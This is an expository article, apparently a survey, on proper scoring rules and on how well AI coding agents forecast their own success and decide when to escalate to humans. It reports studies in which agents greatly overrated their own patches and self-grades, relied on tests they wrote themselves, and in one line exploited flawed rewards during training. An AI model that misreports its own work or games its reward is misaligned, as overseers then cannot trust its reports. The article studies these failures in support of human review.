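At t = 0.9 the penalties are 0.9 and 0.1, a tenth of the regrets of 9 and 1. Multiplying the total loss for a batch of runs by ten therefore gives the batch's extra cost, in units, compared with perfect decisions.

This loss is proper. Accepting has an expected penalty of (1 − p)t and reviewing has one of p(1 − t), so accepting is better exactly when p is above t. An honest forecast therefore always leads to the better choice. But the loss is not strictly proper, because forecasts on the same side of t, such as 0.91 and 0.99, lead to the same decision and get the same penalty.

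To make a rule that is sensitive to more than one threshold, one can add up these losses over all of them, with a weight function w(t) that sets the importance of each:

S(x, y) = ∫₀¹ (loss at threshold t) · w(t) dt

When the run was sound, a forecast of x falls on the wrong side of every threshold above x. When it failed, x is on the wrong side of every threshold below. The integral therefore splits into two penalties:

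after a success: ∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) w(t) dt

after a failure: ∫₀ˣ t w(t) dt

With w(t) = 2 everywhere, these are (1 − x)² and x², which is the Brier score.

Any rule built this way is proper, because an honest forecast gets the best expected score at every threshold and so also when the scores are summed across thresholds. It is strictly proper if w is positive almost everywhere. More surprisingly, every proper rule for yes-or-no outcomes can be built this way, apart from some technical conditions and payments that don't depend on the forecast. The result is usually named after Schervish, who proved it in 1989, but *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) credits the original version to Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

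Reid and Williamson also give a formula for what a dishonest or mistaken forecast costs. If the true probability is p and the report is x, the expected extra penalty is

∫ |p − t| w(t) dt, taken over the thresholds between p and x

Thresholds outside that interval contribute nothing, since the wrong report leads to the same decision as the right one.

The logarithmic score, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, has the weight function 1/(t(1 − t)). This weight is about 11 at a threshold of 0.9 and 101 at 0.99, but it is just as high at 0.1 and 0.01. A forecaster that gives a run a 100% chance of success gets an infinite penalty if the run fails. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes the economist Reinhard Selten's objection that the score treats such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin". The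 paper also reports that a Korean agency's solar flare forecasts got an infinite penalty, although they had a better Brier score than one of their rivals.

### Savage's form

Leonard Savage described the same family of rules in 1971 by a different route. Fix a report x and plot its expected penalty against the true probability p. The result is a straight line, because the expectation is p times one number plus 1 − p times another. Now let G(p) be the expected penalty of a forecaster that always reports honestly. Under a proper rule, the line for x touches this curve at p = x and never passes below it. The curve must therefore be concave, and the lines are its tangents. Going the other way, any concave curve G produces a proper rule:

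S(x, y) = G(x) + (y − x)G′(x)

The weight function is the negative of G's second derivative, so the weight at each threshold measures how sharply G bends there. For the Brier score, G(p) = p(1 − p), and the weight is 2 at every threshold.

In the running example, a run with the right decision has an expected cost of 10(1 − p) or 1, whichever is lower. The curve is therefore flat at 1 until p reaches 0.9, then falls in a straight line to zero. It bends only at 0.9, so all of the scoring rule's weight is at that threshold.

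A concave curve doesn't make honest reporting optimal unless the line for each report is tangent to it. Under the distance penalty that made 1 the best report for a belief of 0.85, an honest forecaster with belief p expects a penalty of 2p(1 − p). This curve is concave and twice the one for the Brier score, but the reports' lines cut through it, so some other report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one.

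### A weight function that peaks near 0.9

Zhu and colleagues use the theorem to define a weighted Brier score. Their weight functions come from the Beta family, a set of curves between 0 and 1 whose two parameters control where the curve peaks and how widely it spreads. For the running example one could choose Beta(10, 2), which has its peak at 0.9:

w(t) = 110·t⁹(1 − t)

The resulting rule is strictly proper and asymmetric. An agent certain of success when the run fails gets a penalty of 5/6, and an agent certain of failure when the run is sound gets 1/6. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally. The table gives the expected extra penalty for three forecasts that are each wrong by 10 percentage points. Each weight function integrates to 1, so the last column is half the extra Brier score.

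| True chance | Report | All weight at 0.9 | Beta(10, 2) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |

The Beta(10, 2) scoring rule penalizes overstating a true probability of 0.85 1.5 times as heavily as understating it by the same amount, and about sixty times as heavily as the same overstatement at 0.40. An honest report still always gets the best expected score, so a user can apply the 0.9 threshold to it without counting the unequal error costs twice.

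The repaired version of the k = 9 score has the weight function 162/(9 − 8t)³, which keeps rising up to t = 1. About 70% of its weight lies above t = 0.9, the threshold that applies when an accepted failure costs as much as ten reviews. Someone who chose the multiplier because of that cost ratio would, even after the repair, mostly be scoring decisions in which a failure costs more than ten reviews.

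Zhu and colleagues illustrate the effect of the weights with three models that forecast disease risk in a simulated population of a million patients. Models 1 and 2 are perfectly calibrated and have the same AUROC (0.831) and the same Brier score. With weights that favour low cut-offs, which suit a disease that is worse to miss than to treat needlessly, Model 1 scores 0.096 and Model 2 scores 0.073, where lower is better. Model 3 is a copy of Model 2 with its risks pushed away from 0.3, towards the extremes. A measure of benefit at the single cut-off of 0.3 is the same for Models 2 and 3, because the change moves no patient's risk across the cut-off. Their weighted scores differ, at 0.073 for Model 2 and 0.076 for Model 3.

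The weighted score splits into the same three terms as the ordinary Brier score. Zhu and colleagues cite the statistician David Hand, who showed that AUROC can be written as an average over thresholds, with weights that depend on the forecaster's own distribution of scores. Comparing two agents by AUROC therefore amounts to assuming different costs for each. Hand's alternative, the H measure, fixes the weights in advance, and for calibrated forecasts it equals a rescaled weighted Brier score.

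### Winkler's asymmetric rules

The phrase "asymmetric scoring rule" often refers to something other than unequal error costs. *Evaluating Probabilities* (Winkler, 1994) addresses how to compare forecasters who face situations of unequal difficulty. An agent that succeeds on 95% of its runs can forecast 0.95 every time and get a Brier score of 0.0475, while one that succeeds on half its runs and always forecasts 0.5 gets 0.25. Neither agent's forecasts distinguish runs that will succeed from runs that will fail, so the difference in their scores doesn't reflect forecasting skill.

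Winkler's quadratic rule corrects for this. Let b be the base rate. The score for a forecast x is

after a success: [(1 − b)² − (1 − x)²] / d

after a failure: [b² − x²] / d

where d is (1 − b)² if x is above b, and b² otherwise. Here higher is better. Always forecasting the base rate earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 1. The agent in the ten-run table, with a base rate of 0.6, scores 0.014, barely better than a constant forecast. *PredictaBoard* (2025) uses this rule to compare programs that predict whether a language model will answer a benchmark question correctly, since the models they predict have different success rates.

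Meteorologists had long dealt with the problem through skill scores, which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the greatest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though forecasters gain less from dishonesty as the number of forecasts grows. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) explains that Winkler's rule stays proper as long as the baseline is a constant. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) applies Winkler's rule to rain forecasts for six American cities, with the frequency of rain in the preceding three years as the baseline.

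Winkler's rule is also a mixture of threshold losses, with a weight of 2/b² below the base rate b and 2/(1 − b)² above it. These weights depend on the base rate, not on the costs of errors. For an agent that succeeds on 20% of its runs, the weight is 50 at thresholds below 0.2 and about 3 above. A user whose threshold is 0.9 would then be judging forecasts mainly by how well they distinguish among runs that have little chance of success. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a proper rule with all its weight at the base rate. The base rate for the ten invented runs is 0.6, which is the right threshold only if an accepted failure costs 2.5 times as much as a review. These rules are good for comparing skill across agents or sets of tasks, but they can't replace a score based on the costs of errors.

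### The quiz reward

Research on language models has arrived at the same mathematics through exams. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, start from a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). Answering is worth

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

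on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer earns −9. That is the running example with abstention in place of review, because accepting a sound run saves 1 unit compared with reviewing it, and accepting a failed one loses 9.

A quiz with one value of t only tests whether the model's confidence is above or below t. If the model states a confidence c and then sits the quiz at every t, answering whenever t is below c, its total reward depends on c itself. With a weight of 2(1 − t) on each quiz, the totals are

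right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t)·t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

This is a reward of 1 for being right, minus the Brier penalty.

The extra 1 for a correct answer matters when the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model with a 30% chance of being right expects to lose 0.21 even if it reports its confidence honestly. It could avoid that loss by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. With the extra 1, an honest model with probability p of being right expects a reward of p², so a better chance of being right always increases its expected reward. Tan and colleagues prove that the calibration penalty can be as large as the correctness reward but no larger. They also found that models exploited rewards that violate such conditions in actual training.

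Since the value of a right answer is fixed at 1, just as the cost of a review is fixed at 1 unit, the quiz weight at t can stand for the share of tasks on which t is the right threshold. Read this way, the Brier score corresponds to a workload that poorly matches what the supervisor of a coding agent faces. Only 1% of its tasks have a threshold above 0.9, meaning that an accepted failure costs more than ten reviews, and on half of them a failure costs less than about one and a half reviews.

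Equal quiz weights put 10% of tasks above 0.9. For a reported confidence of c, they give a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, a rule Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. *Who has the best probabilities?* uses the same formula to score earthquake forecasts, with an earthquake in place of a wrong answer. In Schervish's terms, its weight function is 1/(1 − t), so it penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. When the true chance is 0.8, a report of 0.9 scores 0.039 less on average than a report of 0.8, and a report of 0.7 scores 0.019 less.

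### Two forecasters and a reversal

The choice of weights can determine which of two forecasters scores better. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs have a true success rate of 0.8 and the other 50 have a rate of 0.4. Forecaster A overestimates the success rate of the easier runs, and forecaster B underestimates the success rate of the harder ones.

| | Forecast for the 50 runs at 0.8 | Forecast for the 50 runs at 0.4 | Expected Brier score | Expected cost at a threshold of 0.9 |
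|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.211 | 150 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 100 |

A has a better Brier score than B and a better logarithmic score (0.657 against 0.742). Both have an AUROC of 0.71 because they rank the runs in the same order. But A's user accepts the first 50 runs, ten of which fail and cost 100 units altogether, and reviews the rest for 50 more, so the total is 150 units. B's user reviews every run for 100 units. This is the lowest possible expected cost, because with true success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, accepting any run without review has a higher expected cost than reviewing it.

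B's error is twice as large as A's, 30 percentage points against 15, but it is harmless here because it matters only at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4, while A's matters only between 0.8 and 0.95. B is therefore better when an accepted failure costs between 5 and 20 reviews, and A is better when it costs between about 1.1 and 1.7. At all other costs, the two lead to identical decisions. The Brier score favours A because it gives low thresholds the same weight as high ones. With the Beta(10, 2) weights, A's average extra penalty is 0.022 and B's is close to zero.

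The cost of a single batch is a noisy measure because the number of failures among A's 50 accepted runs varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 failures, or 28 units of cost. A would have a lower cost than B in roughly 2% of such batches, and this would happen far more often if the forecasters were closer in quality.

A plot of the average loss at each threshold, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call a Murphy curve, shows such comparisons at once. With their scaling, the area under the curve is the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve lies below another's everywhere, it is better under every proper rule and nobody needs to choose weights. In their solar flare example, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts beat the Korean agency's in this way. A's and B's curves differ in two separate places, so which forecaster is better depends on the user's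 costs.

### Choosing weights when costs vary or are uncertain

If every task had the same known costs, the best test of a forecaster would be its total cost at the one threshold those costs set, but costs differ between tasks, such as work on documentation pages and work on payment systems. Zhu and colleagues give a medical example in which a young patient and an old one with the same risk may reasonably get different treatment because the young one has more to gain from surgery.

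When costs vary, the weight at each threshold should be the share of tasks that have that threshold, multiplied by those tasks' average failure cost. The failure cost matters because a wrong decision costs L times the threshold loss at t = 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of a failure. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are help pages on which a failure costs as much as 2 reviews, and half are payment changes on which it costs as much as 50. The thresholds are 0.5 and 0.98. Giving them equal weight would be a serious mistake, since 0.98 should get about 96% of the total weight.

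Often nobody knows the costs precisely. Zhu and colleagues suggest finding the weights in medicine by adapting an existing interview method, in which doctors see a series of patients with their estimated risks and say whether they would treat each one. The range of cut-offs is then inferred from their answers. A manager whose team uses agents could do the same with old runs and their forecasts. The exact shape of the weight function seems to matter less than where it puts most of the weight. In a test based partly on data from prostate cancer patients, two weight functions that peaked at 1/8 but had different spreads ranked the models in the same way, while equal weights and a function that peaked above one half gave different rankings.

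Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, find Beta curves unintuitive and prefer an upper and a lower bound, with uniform weighting in between. A team might be confident only that an accepted failure is 5 to 20 times as bad as a review, which puts the threshold between 0.8 and 0.95. Most people would find it easier to agree on those two numbers than on the parameters of a curve. However, a rule with no weight outside the band is not strictly proper. It gives forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 the same score, so if the team later takes on tasks where failure matters less, it can't use the scores to choose a forecaster for them. Adding a small share of the ordinary Brier score fixes this, because a sum of proper rules is proper and the Brier part gives every threshold some weight.

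### Keeping the forecast neutral

The choice of weights would not matter for a forecaster that knows the true probabilities, because reporting them gives the best expected score under every strictly proper rule. The weights matter because real forecasters make errors, and whoever chooses the rule has to decide which errors are worst.

Scoring rules that reflect unequal costs can also matter in training. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) compares two ways to build a classifier for unequal costs. One trains it on a neutral loss and adjusts the threshold afterwards, and the other puts the costs into the training loss. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the two give equally good decisions, but with a very simple model they may not. In the paper's example, which has two input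 features, the line that best separates the cases to accept from the rest has a different slope for each cost ratio. Training a linear model on the neutral loss finds a single slope, and adjusting the threshold shifts the line without changing its slope, whereas training with the costs in the loss finds the right slope for each ratio.

That is an argument for cost-sensitive training when the forecaster is small, such as the logistic regression on three signals that Shaikh used to decide when a junior model should hand over its work. The argument is much weaker for a large model that can represent the probabilities well. Even for a small one, a proper rule with its weight near 0.9 is a possible compromise, because it rewards accuracy most around the threshold while still giving the true probability the best expected score. Reid and Williamson show that a small error at a true probability p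 adds a penalty of about w(p)/2 times the squared error, so the weight function controls where accuracy counts most.

Finocchiaro and colleagues don't recommend cost-sensitive losses in general, and they note that users with different costs can share a neutral forecast. The team that owns the payment system can apply a threshold of 0.98 to the same forecast for which the documentation team uses 0.5. A neutral forecast is also easier to check, because anyone with a record of past runs can see whether those rated 0.95 succeeded 95% of the time. A report of 0.68 from an agent trained with a ninefold penalty can look wrong even when the agent is reporting exactly as it was trained to.

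## How well agents predict their own success

Two teams with different error costs can share one forecast only if it separates successful runs from failed ones, and forecasts from coding agents barely do. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The changes span about four files on average. Other agents running on the same model then estimated the chance of success. They could read the code but not run or change it. Some saw only the task, others part of the run, and others the finished patch.

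| Average forecast of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| With the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

### Before and after the work

The assessors overestimated success by 34 to 55 percentage points when shown the finished patch. Someone who ignored the patches and gave every GPT-5.2-Codex run its true average of 35% would have a Brier score of 0.23. The assessors' score was much worse, at 0.40. The corresponding scores are 0.17 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 0.20 and 0.36 for Claude Opus 4.5.

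Language models predict their own success more accurately on plain questions than on agent tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5 on such questions, while the model's forecasts for finished patches had an error of 0.37. Some of the difference comes from how hard the tasks are. The model answered about three quarters of the questions correctly, and a tendency to give high confidence estimates causes less error when most answers are right.

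The forecasts also ranked the runs poorly. For forecasts made before the run, AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, where 0.5 is chance. For forecasts made with the finished patch, it was 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. These figures are very imprecise because so few runs succeeded. The 95% interval for Claude's AUROC is 0.49 to 0.78 before the run and 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards.

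All three models were slightly better at ranking runs before seeing the patch than after, although no single difference is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. In one case, a patch meant to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser failed. An agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on an exact name that it could not look up. An agent that saw the patch thought the logic was sound and estimated 82%.

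Agents gave failed runs high forecasts far more often than they gave successful runs low ones. Across all models and ways of asking, 62% of the forecasts for failed runs were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful runs were below 0.3. This imbalance could arise without any special difficulty recognizing failure, since an agent that gave every patch 0.8 would produce an even larger one. Overconfidence is still the more common error, and it also does more harm.

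Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before the run averaged 99%, but 78 of the 100 runs failed. With an average that high, only about ten forecasts could have been below 0.9, so a user with a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted about 90 runs or more, including at least about 68 failures. At 10 units per accepted failure, the cost would be at least about 680 units, compared with 100 for reviewing every run.

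Better calibration would prevent most of that loss, but few runs could skip human review. Kaddour and colleagues narrowed the gap with a prompt that asks the agent to look for bugs, and nearly closed it for GPT-5.2-Codex with Platt scaling, a form of recalibration. But when only a third of runs succeed and the forecasts rank them at close to chance, a sizeable group of runs is unlikely to have a 90% success rate. With well-calibrated forecasts, nearly all runs would therefore go to a human.

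Asking a different company's model does not clearly fix overconfidence. In a test with only 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex favoured its own patches, rating them at 74% on average and Gemini's at 51%. But Gemini rated its own patches at 72% and GPT's at 91%, and every combination was overconfident. Agreement between models was not a sign of accuracy either. Before the run, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

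### Contracts worth a dollar

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested older models on simpler work. The researchers asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, and warned them that a later failure would be a very costly mistake. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the problems better than chance. Overconfidence shrank steadily as general ability rose among the Claude models, with no such trend in the other two families. The researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning because a model might otherwise solve the problem before giving its forecast.

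Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python problem. The model could accept or decline each contract, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for a wrong one. Before each decision, they showed it its earlier contracts and their outcomes. To maximize expected profit, a model should accept any contract for which it estimates its chance of success at above 50%. Half the problems were ones that all the models had solved, and half were ones that all had failed. Accepting everything or declining everything would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

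Claude Sonnet 3.5 began by accepting too many contracts, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet 3.5 got no better at ranking the problems, but becoming choosier let it profit from the ranking it already had. Its stated forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate. After a series in which half the contracts were too hard for them, all the models still put their average chance of success above 50%.

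The choices fitted the forecasts well. For each model, and for each level of profit so far, Barkan and colleagues looked for the forecast that best divided accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. They also reveal how much a model seems to dislike losses, because at the threshold it should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

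p_T · u(w + 1) + (1 − p_T) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the profit so far, u(w) is the value the model places on it, and p_T is the threshold. Suppose a model with no profit yet accepts only contracts it gives more than a 70% chance of success. If breaking even has a value of 0 and a gain of $1 has a value of 1, then a loss of $1 has a value of −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. All the models behaved as if they were risk-averse in this sense. Their decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, but were not the best possible because the forecasts were too high.

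The data also fit another explanation. A model that forecasts a 70% chance of success but acts as if the chance were 50%, to correct its own bias, will make the same choices as one that takes the 70% at face value and weighs losses more heavily than gains. Each model also wrote its forecast and decision together in one short reply, which may have made the two more consistent. The stakes were always equal, so the experiment can't show whether a model raises its threshold when failure carries a larger penalty.

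### Does confidence rise or fall during a run?

The two studies had opposite results for Claude models. In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten OpenAI and Claude models work on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier set of software problems. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls and gave a new forecast after every one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more confident and more overconfident as they worked. In the other study, average forecasts for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, 10 points below its actual success rate.

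| | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the forecast | The agent doing the work | A separate agent on the same model |
| When | After every tool call, and again after submission | After 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps |
| What the prompt asks | How likely the agent is to fix the issue with its remaining calls | Whether the approach is sound and whether there are signs of confusion |
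| Claude models | Mainly Sonnet models, up to 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
| Tasks | 499 from SWE-bench Verified | 100 from SWE-bench Pro |

The prompts alone could push the forecasts in different directions. A long run usually accumulates failed commands and abandoned ideas, so an assessor told to look for confusion will find more of it at 75% of the run than at 25%. The working agent has to judge whether it can still finish, and by the later point it may have found the faulty file and written most of a fix.

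The rebound at the end of the run supports this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 put the chance of success at 17% on average when it saw three quarters of the run, but at 61% when it saw the finished patch without the history. The other two models also became more optimistic at that point. The last quarter of a run may bring real progress, but that can't justify an average of 61% when 27% of the runs succeed. The finished patch seems to look much better to the models than the process that produced it.

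The averages also include forecasts made at different points. When an agent finished early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last forecast forward to the remaining steps. Their average therefore includes, late in the run, more and more forecasts made just after an agent decided its work was done. The separate assessors made their last check before the agent made that decision.

Task difficulty can't fully explain the falling confidence, since Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts fell more on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points). Neither study tried both methods on the same model and tasks, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of forecaster, the wording, the timing or the models.

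The Claude results agree on ranking, which matters more in practice. AUROC for Opus 4.5 fell from 0.62 at the first checkpoint to 0.52 at the last. For the Sonnet models, it rose in the early steps and then dropped below its starting value. The Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence on the other tasks slowly caught up. For several of them, ranking improved again when they were asked to reflect after submitting their work. Other models improved during the run, including Gemini 3 Pro, which rose from 0.49 to 0.64, and most of the OpenAI models in the larger study. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without.

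Policies for calling a human partway through a run depend on estimates of success that improve as evidence comes in. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell in 97% of runs, so a rule that called a human whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted nearly all of them.

### Search results and error messages

The output of an agent's tools may also change its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared web search with a code interpreter, using Qwen2.5-3B, a very small language model. The model answered factual questions with and without search, and mathematics problems with and without the ability to run Python. For each set of questions, a third version was trained by reinforcement learning to use the tool. The researchers then averaged the confidence in wrong answers, using only the questions that all three versions got wrong.

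| Questions | No tool | Tool, no extra training | Tool, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised confidence in wrong answers, and code execution lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to each tool's feedback. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can look like support even if it doesn't contain the answer. The agent may also become more confident simply because it has searched.

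The trained agent's confidence was still poorly grounded in mathematics. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition where it solved 18% of the problems, its average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.87. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the type of question, because search was paired with factual questions and code with mathematics. It also doesn't show that larger models respond the same way.

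This explanation has limits in software work. The agents in the SWE-bench Verified experiment could run code after every edit, yet the Sonnet models still became more overconfident. Running a program reveals a mistake only if the mistake causes an error or fails a test, and the agent often writes the test itself. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* that coding agents rely on their own tests when deciding to submit work, and that work that passes those tests is barely less likely to contain a mistake. A test based on the same misunderstanding as the code can give false reassurance, much like a search result that repeats the question's words.

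### Agents that doubt good evidence

Agents are sometimes underconfident. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that forecast world events in October 2025. One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. The agent gave this a 25% chance, and more than 2 million people voted. It had found that 1.1 million people voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which implies a turnout of 1.34 million, but it called the ratio unstable.

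The agent also gave a United Nations ceasefire resolution an 8% chance of passing, after identifying the route by which it later passed. It gave a 10% chance to direct contact between the American and Venezuelan governments, which happened in November. FutureSearch suggests that training against overconfidence may have made the model less likely to state conclusions that its own evidence supports.

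These cases come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they show that the fault exists but not how common it is. Any forecaster's worst misses will include some events it thought unlikely. In one of the examples, the agent was instead overconfident: it gave an 85% chance to a fall of at least 8% in the Argentine peso, which fell by about 5%. Predicting an election is also different from predicting whether one's own patch works. If an agent's forecasts determine which runs get reviewed, though, this kind of caution would be much less harmful than misplaced confidence, because it loses at most one unit for each sound run, while misplaced confidence can lose ten.

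### Newer models

The models in the two coding studies are about a year old or older, a long time in this field. There seems to be no published test of success forecasts comparable to those studies for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, either from outside researchers or in the system cards that AI companies release with new models. There is less evidence on models from the second half of 2026, and most of it comes from tests of something slightly different.

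The closest match is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on two sets of command-line tasks from the task description alone, before starting work. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set and 15 on the other. Two much smaller models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On the harder set, all the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell. GLM-5.2's errors are well below the 35 to 77 points that the older coding models showed before their runs. The tasks were different, so this gap can't be attributed to better calibration.

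In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt a program from its compiled version and documentation, then graded their own work from 0 to 100. Hidden tests set the official score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points too high on average, often giving themselves a score near 80 regardless of the result. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50 on the tests.

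Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 for two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. But its accuracy on these tasks was 96.8%, which left very little room for overrating. When rebuilding the PHP language, it and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed around 70 but scored 7 and 14.5. These grades estimate the share of tests passed, not the probability of success. A program that passes 96.7% of its tests has failed if success means passing all of them, so a user can't compare such a grade with a probability threshold of 0.9.

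Some agents look much better at ranking. In *GraphACM* (2026), stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.769 across simulated household chores, everyday apps and online shopping, with three models that included GPT-5.4-mini. The experiment counted a task as a success if at least half of ten attempts worked, so it measured whether agents can spot hard tasks. But an operator usually has one finished run and wants to know whether it worked. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that an AUROC pooled across tasks mixes real foresight with differences in task difficulty. An agent can score well by giving low forecasts to hard tasks, even if it can't tell which attempts at a given task will succeed.

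Cuadron and Gupta largely removed that shortcut. They collected 1,090 pairs of implementations, each pair containing one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same request by the same model. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had to accept or reject each implementation. They could write and run their own tests, but were not told who had written the code. On average they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

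The models differed mainly in which mistake they tended to make. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect versions. The three OpenAI models were stricter and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The models gave verdicts without probabilities, so the results don't measure calibration, and the test left out the easy cases that real work contains. If half of 100 patches were faulty, even the least lenient model in the first group would accept about 38 faulty ones, which would cost some 385 units. Having a human review all 100 would cost 100 units.

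## Whether models act on the costs they are told

A model that decides for itself when to call a human can misjudge its chance of success, as the coding agents did, or it can state a reasonable chance and then make a choice that doesn't follow from it. Suppose the programmer had told the agent behind the 85% forecast that an accepted failure is as bad as ten reviews. Merging the patch unread would then be the wrong choice even if the forecast were correct, because the chance of success would have to be at least 90% to justify skipping the review. To decide well, a model needs both accurate forecasts and choices that weigh them against the costs. The two faults can also cancel out, so that an overconfident but very cautious model calls a human in about the right number of cases.

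### Thresholds inferred from behaviour

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to isolate the choice by giving the models the probability. They turned records of human decisions into short scenarios and had eight models predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each scenario included an accuracy signal, a sentence on how well a simple decision tree predicts cases of that kind. For example, one signal was that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

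Each test had two turns. In the first, the model made its prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to act on it or escalate to a human. In the basic version, nobody told the model what an error or an escalation would cost.

All eight models escalated less often as accuracy rose, but their escalation rates differed widely. The researchers summarised each model by its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which a straight line fitted to its escalation rates crosses 50%. For example, a line that falls from 80% escalation at 60% accuracy to 40% escalation at 80% accuracy gives a threshold of 75%. The last column below converts each threshold into the cost ratio that would justify it, using the formula 1 − c/L.

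| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none is high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none is high enough |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. Size and family don't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model is 25 points more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger of the two GPT-5 models is 38 points less cautious than the smaller one.

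The models were given no costs to follow, so these thresholds are defaults rather than errors. Someone who swaps one model for another without stating any costs may therefore change the escalation policy without noticing. If accepting a failure costs as much as ten reviews, GPT-5-nano's default happens to be about right, but GPT-5-mini's would let through much of the work that needs review.

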